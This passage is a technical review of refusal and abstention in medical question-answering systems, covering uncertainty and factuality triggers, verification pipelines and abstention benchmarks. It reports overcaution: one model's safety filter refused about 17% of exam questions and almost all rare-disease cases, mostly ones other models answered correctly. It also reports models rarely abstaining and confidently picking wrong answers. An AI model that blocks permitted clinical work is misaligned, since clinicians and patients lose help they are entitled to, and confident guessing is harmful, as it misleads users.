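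Its proposed remedy is a correctness probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict, before the model answers, whether the answer will be right. A formula then combines this prediction with the entropy score. The paper reports that the combination improved AUROC on all three of its question sets. In its detailed results, however, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the average AUROC across the four models from 0.83 to 0.84 on trivia but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.74 on biomedical questions from BioASQ and from 0.70 to 0.69 on medical exam questions. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so these changes could be due to chance, but they give little reason to expect the probe to solve the problem for medical answers.

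Asking a model to check its own answer may not help much either. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) reports a test in which five small models judged whether their own answers were correct. On science questions that require reasoning, Qwen-7B's AUROC was 0.56 with average token probability and 0.89 with self-checking. On questions designed around common misconceptions, self-checking raised its AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.67, and lowered the AUROC of three of the other models, in one case from 0.56 to 0.36. These weren't medical questions, but the pattern would be expected if a model uses the same false belief to answer and to check.

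Showing a model evidence against its answer is more useful than telling it to doubt the answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, and showing it irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones. Documents containing counter-evidence changed wrong answers more often than right ones in every test. For HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, they changed 15.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.7% of the right ones. But because right answers are much more common, a system that refused whenever the answer changed would withhold about 35 right answers and 10 wrong ones out of 1,000 unanimous answers. It would still release more than 50 wrong ones.

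Documents in the prompt can also create false confidence. When Han and colleagues gave models one correct and one misleading web page, reversing the order of the pages changed 11% to 25% of the answers, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B answered with near certainty that exercise lowers cholesterol when the correct page came first, and that it doesn't when the misleading page came first. Asking again with the pages in the same order would not have revealed the effect of page order, so a system that retrieves documents should shuffle them between samples.

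### True claims, wrong answers

A model can reach a wrong conclusion from facts that are all correct. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, a test detects 99% of cases, and 5% of healthy people also test positive. A model might state all of this accurately and conclude that someone with a positive result almost certainly has the disease. The actual chance is

0.001 × 0.99 / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%.

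A factuality score can miss a wrong conclusion about whether a particular patient is ill, because a fact-checker would find support for each medical fact in the answer and no medical database has an entry on that patient's condition. An uncertainty trigger may catch the error if the model makes it in only some of its attempts, because repeated answers will then disagree.

Patient-specific mistakes such as the amoxicillin recommendation are harder to catch because the model may make them consistently, and because FAITH scores the claims in the answer while the patient's allergy appears only in the question. A designer could also extract claims from the question and check whether the recommended drug is contraindicated by the patient's conditions. The checker would have to reliably distinguish a treatment from a contraindication, which FAITH's formula probably doesn't do.

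A model's explanation may also differ from the process that produced its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) measured how faithful six models' clinical reasoning was and found an average score of 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for wrong ones. It suggests that models sometimes reach the correct option by a shortcut and then justify it in plausible clinical language. When that happens, a fact-checker that approves the explanation has not checked how the model reached its answer.

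### Rare conditions

Both triggers could fail on a rare disease if the model has learned something false about it and the database has no entry for it. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what models know about such subjects by turning facts from UMLS into 3,000 true-or-false statements, with three false statements for every true one. The models were right about 95% of the statements on proteins but only 41% of those on signs and symptoms. A program that always answered "false" would get about 75%. The categories with the most errors included unusual terms such as swallow syncope (fainting while swallowing), and their terms tended to appear less often in medical papers.

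The poor result for symptoms may come partly from how Li and colleagues wrote the false statements. They replaced one entity in a true fact with a random entity of the same type, then checked that the new statement was not in their collection of facts. Many diseases share symptoms, so some of the statements labeled false may be true. Most of the models were also small, and all are now old.

When a search program supplied relevant facts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from about 85% to 96.5%, and its accuracy on the true statements rose from 64% to 99%. But the program searched the same facts that Li and colleagues had used to write the statements. This is close to the best case for an outside source, since a real database will lack some of the facts that a patient's question depends on.

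### Combining two verdicts

A simple way to use both triggers is to withhold an answer if either one fires. A more lenient rule withholds it only if both fire. The table uses invented numbers to compare these rules on 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong. Each trigger withholds 150 answers, including 60 that both withhold.

| Rule | Answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Accuracy of released answers |
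|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality trigger alone | 150 | 55 | 94.7% |
| Uncertainty trigger alone | 150 | 60 | 95.3% |
| Withhold if either objects | 240 | 80 | 97.4% |
| Withhold only if both object | 60 | 35 | 93.1% |

A system that withholds an answer when either trigger fires has the highest accuracy, but it withholds 240 answers, 90 more than either trigger alone. A fair test would tighten the uncertainty trigger until it also withheld 240. If the 90 additional answers it withheld included fewer than 20 wrong ones, using both triggers would be better.

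A program can also combine the two scores before applying a threshold, which lets a very bad result on one outweigh a mildly good result on the other. Han and colleagues' conflict-aware score does this with the model's confidence c and a detector's estimate r of the chance that the answer is confidently wrong:

score = (1 − α)c − αr.

α was set to 0.5. Using the detector alone reduced the gain on misleading pages from 33 points to 24, so confidence added useful information even where it was a poor trigger by itself.

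### CHECK: both checks on every answer

*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes CHECK, a system that runs a database check and an uncertainty classifier side by side. In the database check, a language model judges separately whether the database supports an answer and whether it contradicts it. CHECK classifies an answer as a fact if the database only supports it, and as a hallucination (a fluent but false statement) if the database only contradicts it. If the database does neither, the answer falls in a coverage gap. If it does both, CHECK records a judgement error, which may mean that the database is inconsistent.

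The classifier doesn't use the database. Five language models process the finished answer and calculate the probability of each token, given the words before it. The classifier then looks for flat probability distributions, which suggest doubt, and for disagreement between the models. It measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities, p and q:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

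If one model gives SMN1 a probability of 0.9 and SOD1 0.1, and another reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.76. If the two models agree exactly, the divergence is 0. A comparison between models can therefore expose an error that one model repeats with confidence, as long as the others haven't learned it too. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues call errors learned from false or outdated training data contamination, and they rely on the database to catch these errors.

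CHECK compares the two results as follows:

| Database check | Classifier | What CHECK does |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | Confirms the answer |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | Marks the answer as a hallucination, which a developer can have the model rewrite |
| Hallucination | Fact | Alerts the user and sends the answer to a person, who looks for contamination |
| Fact | Hallucination | Alerts the user and sends the answer to a person, who looks for faulty logic |
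| Coverage gap | Either | Uses the classifier's verdict and asks a person to confirm it |

The published rules leave out judgement errors, though these were rare.

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues tested the database check on 1,500 answers from Llama 3.3 70B to questions about clinical trials. They asked 15 questions about each of 100 trials, such as who could take part and what side effects occurred. Depending on the condition, they gave the model only the trial's title, the full record from a public registry, or a summary they had produced from that record.

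| What the model saw | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, CHECK reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. But the model was given the title in the first case and the summary in the second, so the reduction came from better information, not from CHECK refusing or correcting answers.

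The summaries, written by a Llama model, also served as the database for the check, and the 15 questions match the summaries' 15 headings. A model that copied the right passage would therefore get the label "fact" even if the summary was wrong. For example, one printed summary describes a trial of a cancer therapy in 11 children, with no comparison group, and concludes that the trial demonstrated the therapy's efficacy and safety. A trial of that design can't establish either, but an answer that repeated the conclusion would pass the check.

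### How independent is CHECK's classifier?

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 on answers about clinical trials. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues trained it on the database check's labels and tested it on the same kind of label, so the AUROC measures how well it reproduces the database check, which may differ from how well it detects false answers. If the database check makes systematic mistakes, the classifier can learn them, and agreement between the two is then weaker evidence that an answer is right.

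The training data came from answers based on titles and answers based on summaries, and nearly all the hallucinations were in the title-based answers. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising answers written from little information, for instance because they are vaguer. Given the shares in the table, a score that indicated only whether the model had seen the title or the summary would have an AUC of about 0.85. Testing the classifier only on title-based answers would remove this advantage.

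Despite an AUC of 0.95, the classifier caught only 66% of the hallucinations in the test set (about 54 of 82) at the cut-off the researchers used. It also wrongly flagged about 15 of the 372 facts. If a system withheld every flagged answer, it would still answer about 85% of questions, and accuracy among the released answers would be 93%, up from 82% without withholding. This is a useful improvement, but about one in 14 released answers would still be wrong.

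On another test, about 60 disorders listed in UMLS, the AUC was 0.96, but the balance of errors was reversed. The classifier caught 97% of the false paragraphs and wrongly flagged 21% of the true ones. A system using a cut-off chosen on the clinical trials would therefore refuse far more correct answers about these disorders. GPT-4o had written the false paragraphs on request, and such paragraphs may be easier to detect than mistakes a model makes when asked for accurate text. For single claims instead of whole paragraphs, the AUC was 0.90 on the trials and 0.76 on the disorders.

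CHECK uses the classifier's verdict on coverage gaps, but the classifier's training data excluded coverage gaps because they had no clear label. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues had people review the ten coverage gaps that the classifier rated most likely to be hallucinations and the ten it rated least likely. The reviewers agreed with the classifier on 19 of the 20. A random sample of the roughly 435 coverage gaps among the answers based on titles alone would be a better test, because the 20 reviewed were the cases in which the classifier was most certain.

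Sending all disagreements and coverage gaps to people would also create a lot of work. If the classifier performed as it did on the test set, people would have to review about 41% of the answers based on titles: the 29% with coverage gaps and another 12% on which the two checks disagreed. They would have to review about 6% of the answers based on summaries. CHECK is therefore much more practical when the model already has good information.

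On MedQA, the researchers used the classifier to decide which questions deserved more computation. GPT-4o got 87.7% right when it answered directly and 90.9% when it reasoned step by step. They then had it answer the riskiest 40% of questions 12 times each and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy to 92.1%. Using CHECK this way added about 1.2 points, or 15 questions, and step-by-step reasoning added the other 3.2 points. The researchers did not report a test that repeated a random 40% of questions instead, so some of those 15 might have come from repetition alone.

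The classifier's AUC on MedQA was again 0.95, but this isn't comparable with the AUROCs for uncertainty scores discussed earlier. The AUC measures how well the classifier separates right options from wrong ones across all four choices for every question, including wrong options that GPT-4o would never have picked. A refusal trigger has to detect when the option the model chose is wrong, which is harder.

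### A second model for doubtful cases

Checking every answer is expensive, so some systems run a second check only when the model seems unsure. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, sample ten answers from a model and calculate their mean pairwise distance, which is one minus the average degree to which one answer implies another. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. With two thresholds, t₁ and t*, the system then follows these rules:

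- if the distance is below t₁, accept the answer;
- if it is above t*, treat the answer as a hallucination;
- otherwise, sample ten answers from a second model, the verifier, and accept the answer only if the two models' replies are similar enough.

The second check compares the models with each other, not with a medical source, so it can't catch an error that both models share. A developer could replace the verifier with a fact-checker such as FAITH and keep the same thresholds.

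The added computation, as a multiple of the cost of the first stage, is approximately

p × N_v / N_t,

where p is the share of questions sent to the verifier, and N_v and N_t are the numbers of parameters in the verifier and the answering model. If a model with 7 billion parameters sends 40% of its questions to a verifier with 70 billion, the second stage costs four times as much as the first. Sending every question would cost ten times as much.

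Xue and colleagues tested the method on three sets of general questions, using combinations of five older models. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, checking every answer would raise AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. Sending 40% to 49% of questions to the verifier achieved 70% of the maximum improvement, but achieving 95% required sending 72% to 87%. Selective checking therefore avoids many verifier calls only if the developer accepts a smaller improvement. Calling a weak verifier too often could make results worse, and an intermediate number of calls worked best when the answering model was stronger than the verifier.

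The method accepts confident errors without checking them. If it accepted every unanimous answer that Qwen3-8B gave on MedQA, it would release wrong answers to about 8% of all questions, no matter how good the verifier was. Lowering t₁ can't prevent this, because unanimous answers already have a distance close to 0. Catching these errors requires sending at least some unanimous answers to the verifier.

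### Consulting a vocabulary after the model abstains

The framework that Ranjan and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research and the Indian Institute of Technology Jammu consults SNOMED CT only if the model explicitly expresses uncertainty by labeling at least one option of a question "unknown". Otherwise, it keeps the first labels.

On the MedReason questions, GPT-5.5 gave a definite label to 97.6% of the options, and 94.2% of those labels were right. It gave about 225 wrong definite labels and labelled only 95 options unknown. DeepSeek-R1 gave about 340 wrong definite labels and labelled just 14 options unknown. The model judges all of a question's options again if it labels any of them unknown, so some of these errors are rechecked. But if it gives four definite labels, the system never consults the vocabulary, even if one of them is wrong.

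The reported gain for DeepSeek-R1 is also too large for this procedure to have produced. The share of correct labels rose from 91.1% to 93.4%, about 92 options, but the 14 unknown labels could have led to new judgements on at most 56 options. GPT-5.5's results have a similar problem, so the size of the improvement is doubtful for both models.

The second round nearly eliminated abstention. On MedReason, GPT-5.5's coverage, the share of options given a definite label, rose to 99.5%, and the accuracy of those labels rose to 96.6%. On MedQA, coverage rose from 98.6% to 99.9%, but accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.5%. A hospital most concerned with avoiding errors might prefer to keep the first round's abstentions.

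A more sensitive trigger would send more errors to the second round. GPT-5.5 stated a confidence for each label, and these scores had an AUROC of 0.69 when the model relied on its own knowledge. The system could therefore consult SNOMED CT for definite labels with low confidence as well as for unknown ones. It would still miss high-confidence errors. Ranjan and colleagues warn against relying too much on abstention as a safety signal in clinics.

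### Accuracy, coverage and cost

The three systems did different tasks, so their results don't show which is best. CHECK's accuracy and coverage in the table are estimates for its classifier alone, assuming the system withholds every answer the classifier flags.

| | Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues (CHECK) | Xue and colleagues | Ranjan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the second check runs | On every answer | When repeated answers partly disagree | When the model labels an option unknown |
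| Effect on accuracy | From 82% to 93% of answers | AUROC up by 0.07 to 0.10 if the verifier checks everything | From 92.0% to 96.2% of labels (GPT-5.5, MedReason) |
| Coverage | About 85% | Depends on the thresholds | From 97.6% to 99.5% |
| Extra cost | Five models process every answer, and a sixth step checks the database | p × N_v / N_t times the first stage | New judgements on at most 95 of 1,000 questions |
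| Confident errors | The database can catch them | Pass unchecked | Pass unchecked unless another option is unknown |

Using a model's uncertainty to decide which answers to check takes little effort, but it makes confident errors less likely to be checked, and those are the errors an outside source is best able to catch. A hospital could instead choose answers by the harm a mistake might do, for example by checking every answer that recommends a drug or a dose, however confident the model is.

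The hospital could also check a random sample of confident answers. Suppose a fact-checker needs four model calls per answer, as in the earlier estimate for FAITH. Checking all of 1,000 answers would take 4,000 calls, and checking the 400 most uncertain would take 1,600. Adding a random tenth of the other 600 would take 240 more. These extra checks would stop few errors directly, but clinicians could review the same sample to estimate how often confident answers are wrong. With 300 reviewed answers and a true error rate of 13.4%, the estimate would usually be within four percentage points of the true rate, which is accurate enough to decide whether to check every confident answer.

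## What happens when refusal is left to the model

An outside threshold needs a score, a cut-off and marked answers for choosing the cut-off. Telling the model that it may decline, and letting it decide when, is simpler. But GPT-6 Sol rarely answered "I don't know" on MetaMedQA, which casts doubt on this approach. Three medical benchmarks from 2026 test it more directly. MedAbstain deletes a fact from the question, while MedQAbstain and CLEAR delete the right answer from the options.

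### Deleting a fact from the question

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, which is built from MedQA and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without a key fact, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1 mini listed the important facts in each question and removed the one that mattered most for the answer. Without the signs in the patient's leg, for example, the ALS question would also fit spinal muscular atrophy, which would make SMN1 a reasonable choice.

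The table shows MedQA results for five of the more than 20 models, which answered directly with a letter. The accuracy columns come from the versions without an abstain option.

| Model | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy, fact missing | Abstained, full question | Abstained, fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 56.2% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 54.5% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
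| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1% | 47.7% | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 48.9% |

GPT-4.1 was 13 points less accurate without the fact, but it never abstained. All four OpenAI models had an abstention rate of exactly zero in every condition, even GPT-4.1 nano, which was close to guessing in some of them. That is suspicious, and the experiment may have recorded their answers incorrectly. The prompt also discouraged abstention by asking the models to make their best effort to select the correct answer.

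Qwen2.5-7B abstained most often, and this helped somewhat. It was right on about 62% of the questions it still answered, compared with 54% when it had no option to abstain. But when Machcha and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt, its abstention rate on the full questions fell from 38% to 12%. Asking it to reason step by step, without examples, raised the rate to 60%. A hospital would struggle to plan around a refusal rate that depends so heavily on the prompt.

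Human annotators also reviewed 49 of the questions with a missing fact and judged that an expert would abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models abstained on seven, and the annotators agreed with five of those refusals, which gives a recall of 13% and a precision of 71%. Since abstaining was right for 78% of the questions, seven random refusals would have had about the same precision.

### Conformal prediction

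MedAbstain measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of options instead of a single answer. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, here 90% of the time, and sets aside some questions with known answers for calibration. For each of these, a program calculates

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gave to the right answer y. It then finds the value q̂ that 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score is at most q̂:

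C(x) = { y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q̂ }.

If q̂ is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. In the ALS example, where the model gives 0.5 to SMN1, 0.4 to SOD1 and 0.1 to a virus, the set is SMN1 and SOD1. A larger set means more uncertainty, so a system could answer only when the set has one option.

The 90% applies to all questions together, provided that new questions resemble the calibration questions, but not separately to the questions with one-option sets. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have such sets, and the right answer is missing from the set for 100 of the 1,000. If the model is overconfident, all 100 could be among the 400, and a quarter of the released answers would be wrong. Limiting that error rate requires a procedure such as Dong and Shinnou's.

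Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an abstain option raises uncertainty far more than removing a fact does, but in their results this holds mainly for the weaker models. Part of the increase comes simply from adding a sixth option. A model that guesses at random needs an average of 4.5 out of five options to include the right one 90% of the time, and 5.4 out of six. The smallest Qwen model's average set grew by almost exactly this much, from 4.38 to 5.32 options. For the four most accurate models on MedQA, removing the fact had the larger effect. GPT-4.1's average set grew from 1.94 options to 2.05 with the abstain option and to 2.65 without the fact.

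GPT-4.1's probabilities changed when a fact was removed from the question, even though its recorded choices never included abstaining. This is good evidence for using a trigger outside the model that withholds answers based on uncertainty. A system could also withhold an answer when the probability of the abstain option reaches a threshold, say 20%, even if another option is more probable.

### Deleting the right answer

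Deciding whether a question still has enough information to answer takes judgement. Removing the correct option avoids this, because every remaining answer is wrong and the model should always decline. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, did this with standard medical question sets to make MedQAbstain. They added the option "I abstain" and described the choice as safety-critical, with clinical consequences. They also varied the difficulty of the wrong options and asked the models how confident they were. Leading models rarely abstained, even when shown only the options without the question.

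Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, varied the wording of the option to decline. They tested 17 models on MedMCQA, MedQA and JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of difficult real cases that ask the doctor what to do next. They replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Random choice among the four options would give 25%. The average rates across all models followed the same order on every question set.

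One possible excuse for the difference is that "None of the Above" correctly describes the options here, while "I don't know" would be false for a model that has worked out the right diagnosis for itself. But that model would still have more reason to choose "I don't know" than a diagnosis it believed to be wrong. Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings has taught models to favour answers that seem helpful, though they did not test this.

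In another test, the models could also choose "None of the Above" if they could rule out every answer, or "I don't know" if they weren't sure. On average, they chose "I don't know" for 8% of MedMCQA questions, 9% of MedQA questions and 5% of JAMA cases. They chose wrong answers for an average of 63%, 52% and 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Adding the "I don't know" option sometimes increased wrong answers, but several of the changes were small. GPT-5.2's wrong answers on the JAMA cases rose by 3 percentage points, which could be chance with 400 questions.

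Models also declined less often when there were more wrong options. As the number of wrong options rose from one to three, GPT-5.2's abstention rate on the JAMA cases fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy when the right answer was present. Step-by-step reasoning helped a little, raising the average abstention rate by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases.

Guo and colleagues define the "humility deficit" as a model's accuracy when the right answer is present minus its abstention rate when that answer is absent, and report that it generally grows with model size. The deficit can grow even if larger models decline more often when they should. For example, if a small model has 40% accuracy and 20% abstention, and a large one has 80% and 45%, the deficit rises from 20 points to 35. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 declined more often than the older GPT-4o (about 50%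 against 30%), which contradicts the paper's statement that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models.

Unlike patients' questions, these tests list answer options, so they partly measure how well a model resists wrong suggestions. They show most clearly that wording affects how often a model declines. The same model, given the same cases, declined twice as often under one label as under another. A threshold applied to an answer's score outside the model doesn't depend on such a label, although the prompt that produces the answer can still affect the score.

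### Answering, asking or passing the case on

Refusal is a poor response when the patient could easily supply the missing information. For a patient who reports only a fever, a question about coughing or a stiff neck would help more than a refusal. The researcher Maximin Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a thoughtful clinician would ask for more information about an unfamiliar patient, whereas the models he tested gave confident recommendations.

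In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models name a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or defer the case to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic cases covering 49 diseases and showed each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, for a total of 200 situations. The models were not told how much evidence was still hidden. A model that asked could then pick a question from a list, see the answer from the case record, and either diagnose or defer.

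In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra) did not all take the same action. When all the evidence was available, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen asked for more evidence in half, although the record contained no more. Whether a patient would get an answer therefore depended largely on the choice of model.

Yang and Wu also tested Qwen on the same situations with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. Their percentages imply these counts:

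| | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Accuracy of diagnoses | 77% | 72% |

The extra choices made Qwen less useful without making it safer. They prevented 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses, but nearly as many new ones appeared elsewhere, and 43 of the 105 right diagnoses were lost. Some of the loss is due to the experiment's design, which had no way to reply to Qwen's questions as a real patient could. In 25 of the 50 full-evidence situations, Qwen asked for information that did not exist, and these were counted as unanswered.

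Qwen's questions were not especially informative either. In 105 situations, Yang and Wu compared the question Qwen chose with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own question and 57% of the time after a random one, and those diagnoses were right 65% and 67% of the time, respectively. Choosing the question may have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis, but there is no sign that it made the diagnoses more accurate. The cases also had no agreed label for when a doctor would want to take over, so the experiment can't show which deferrals were appropriate.

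### Training a model to abstain

If prompts work poorly, developers can train the model to decline. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. They trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of answerable questions and questions with something missing. Besides a point for following the required format, the rewards were:

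| Output | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the wrong reason | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right reason | −1 | 1 |

On a mixed test that included some medical questions, the trained model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before training, and correctly explained what was wrong with 55.1%, up from 0.6%. It also declined 20.4% of the answerable questions, up from 18.8%. Much of the improvement didn't require training, since the original model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and correctly explained what was wrong with 44.4% when given five examples in the prompt.

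The rewards teach the model to recognise unanswerable questions, but not to withhold answers that are probably wrong. On an answerable question, a wild guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. A model trained this way should therefore answer the complete ALS question by naming a gene, however unsure it is.

Other methods do reward a model for withholding its own errors. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, asked why models trained like this make fewer errors than the original model with an outside threshold, when both answer the same share of questions. The trained model might be better at picking which answers to withhold, or it might simply give better answers. They separated these effects with the formula

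risk = r₀/c − G − D(1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate without refusals, and c is coverage. G is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers released. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model answered wrongly.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 25 answers, 21 of them wrong. D is then 84%, and 19 of the 75 released answers are wrong, or 25%. A trained model might also withhold 25 answers with the same D, but correct four more of the released answers than it makes wrong. Then 15 of its 75 released answers would be wrong, or 20%, and the lower error rate would come entirely from better answers.

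The real results were close to this. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from G, which averaged 5.1%. A threshold on a weaker score, the average log-probability of the words, gave a D of only 59.5%. Comparing TruthRL with that score alone would have made training look much better at abstaining than it is.

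Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly, then applied an outside threshold. When a correctness probe supplied the score, the error rate averaged 1.5 points below TruthRL's at the same coverage and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the questions weren't medical, but the formula doesn't depend on the subject.

TruthRL was also hard to adjust. If abstaining earns a reward of *a*, a model that maximises its average reward should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 correspond to cut-offs of 75%, 50% and 25%, so they should produce very different refusal rates. But the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen3-8B answered 77%, 78% and 79%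 at the three rewards.

An outside threshold needs maintenance when the model changes. Training for accuracy often weakened scores based on the model's probabilities or repeated answers, particularly in Llama 3.1. The probe held up better, partly because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to each trained model. A hospital that updates its model should therefore measure the trigger's AUROC again, even if the new model is more accurate.

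### Safety refusals on exam questions

A model can also decline medical questions for reasons that have little to do with whether it would answer them correctly. In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on MedQA's English test set (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, 2026). The model refused 222 questions, or 17.4%.

| Model | Refused | Right, out of all questions | Right, out of questions answered |
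|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 95.0% | about 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 94.3% | about 94% |

Fable 5 got no credit on 258 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 incorrectly. On 215 of the 258, all three other models answered correctly. Even if those 215 included all 36 that Fable 5 got wrong, the other three models all correctly answered at least 179 (81%) of the questions it refused. If the refusals had tracked difficulty, most would have been on questions that were also hard for the other models.

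Refusals varied with the subject. About 92% of the questions Fable 5 refused came from Step 1 of the US licensing exam, which covers basic science, compared with 45% of those it answered. On RareBench, which asks for ten possible diagnoses from a patient's signs, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. With a more neutral prompt, it still refused 1,011. Under that prompt, it refused 99.7% of cases in a collection where the reviewed cases were mostly severe inherited metabolic diseases, and 48.8% in one where the answered cases were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. The paper attributes these two percentages to the first prompt, but they match the case counts only for the second.

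The refusals may have come from a separate filter rather than the answering model, since every RareBench refusal in the first run was an empty reply with a refusal code. On another exam set, 39 of the 305 refusals contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had blocked. Anthropic describes a safeguard against dangerous uses of biology and chemistry, but Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether it caused these refusals. They ran each question only once, and later versions of the model may behave differently.

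### Consequences for an outside trigger

Refusals from a safety filter reduce coverage before a factuality or uncertainty trigger has an answer to score. If the filter blocks 17.4% of questions and the trigger withholds 20% of the remaining answers, the system answers only 66% of questions. A developer who set the trigger's threshold using another model's answers would not expect coverage this low. The system should record the two kinds of refusal separately, because loosening the threshold can't recover an answer the filter blocked.

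If a blocked question is harmless, the system can send it to another model. The outside trigger should then score the second model's answer, using a threshold chosen for that model. On MedQA, sending the questions Fable 5 refused to any one of the other three models would have raised the share of all questions answered correctly from 79.7% to at least 93.8%. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar fallback to Opus 4.8, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of it in 1,945 refusals.

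When a question lacks necessary information, the remedy is different: the system needs to ask for it. The MedAbstain results suggest that an uncertainty trigger responds to missing information to some extent. A factuality trigger may not, since the medical claims in the answer can still be true. Neither score identifies what to ask. A developer could have the model list the missing facts after a trigger has withheld its answer. The system could then ask for those facts instead of refusing in some cases, and it would still release every answer that passed the trigger.

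### Harm from an unexplained refusal

None of these experiments tracked what users did after a refusal. Yang and Wu note that an inappropriate deferral could delay care or add to clinicians' work. In their test, the extra choices raised the number of situations in which Qwen made no diagnosis by 46%, from 63 to 92.

An empty reply is worse than a deferral because the user has to guess the reason. Suppose a parent asks whether a baby's fever can wait until morning and gets no answer. Rewording the question might help if the system blocked the topic, calling a doctor might help if it found a false claim in its draft, and giving the baby's age might help if it needed that information. The parent might also take the silence to mean that the fever isn't urgent, or try another chatbot that confidently gives a wrong answer.

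For a doctor, the more likely harms are lost time and lost trust. A specialist who enters the signs of a rare metabolic disease and gets a blank reply learns nothing about the patient. If most refusals are for questions the doctor knows are routine, the doctor may start to ignore all refusals, including one triggered by a real contradiction with medical knowledge.

The triggers can supply part of the explanation for a refusal, such as the claim that FAITH scored lowest or the conflicting answers that produced a high uncertainty score. A doctor could use either to decide what to look up. Showing a patient the doubtful answer would defeat much of the purpose of withholding it, so the reply should give the reason in general terms and say whom to contact. Even when the system withholds everything else, it can show advice on emergency symptoms that clinicians have approved beforehand.

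A model's own explanations for refusing also need checking. When Abstain-R1 declined an unanswerable question, its explanation of the problem was correct 81% of the time. A medical system that made the same kind of mistake might send a patient for a test that would not settle the question.
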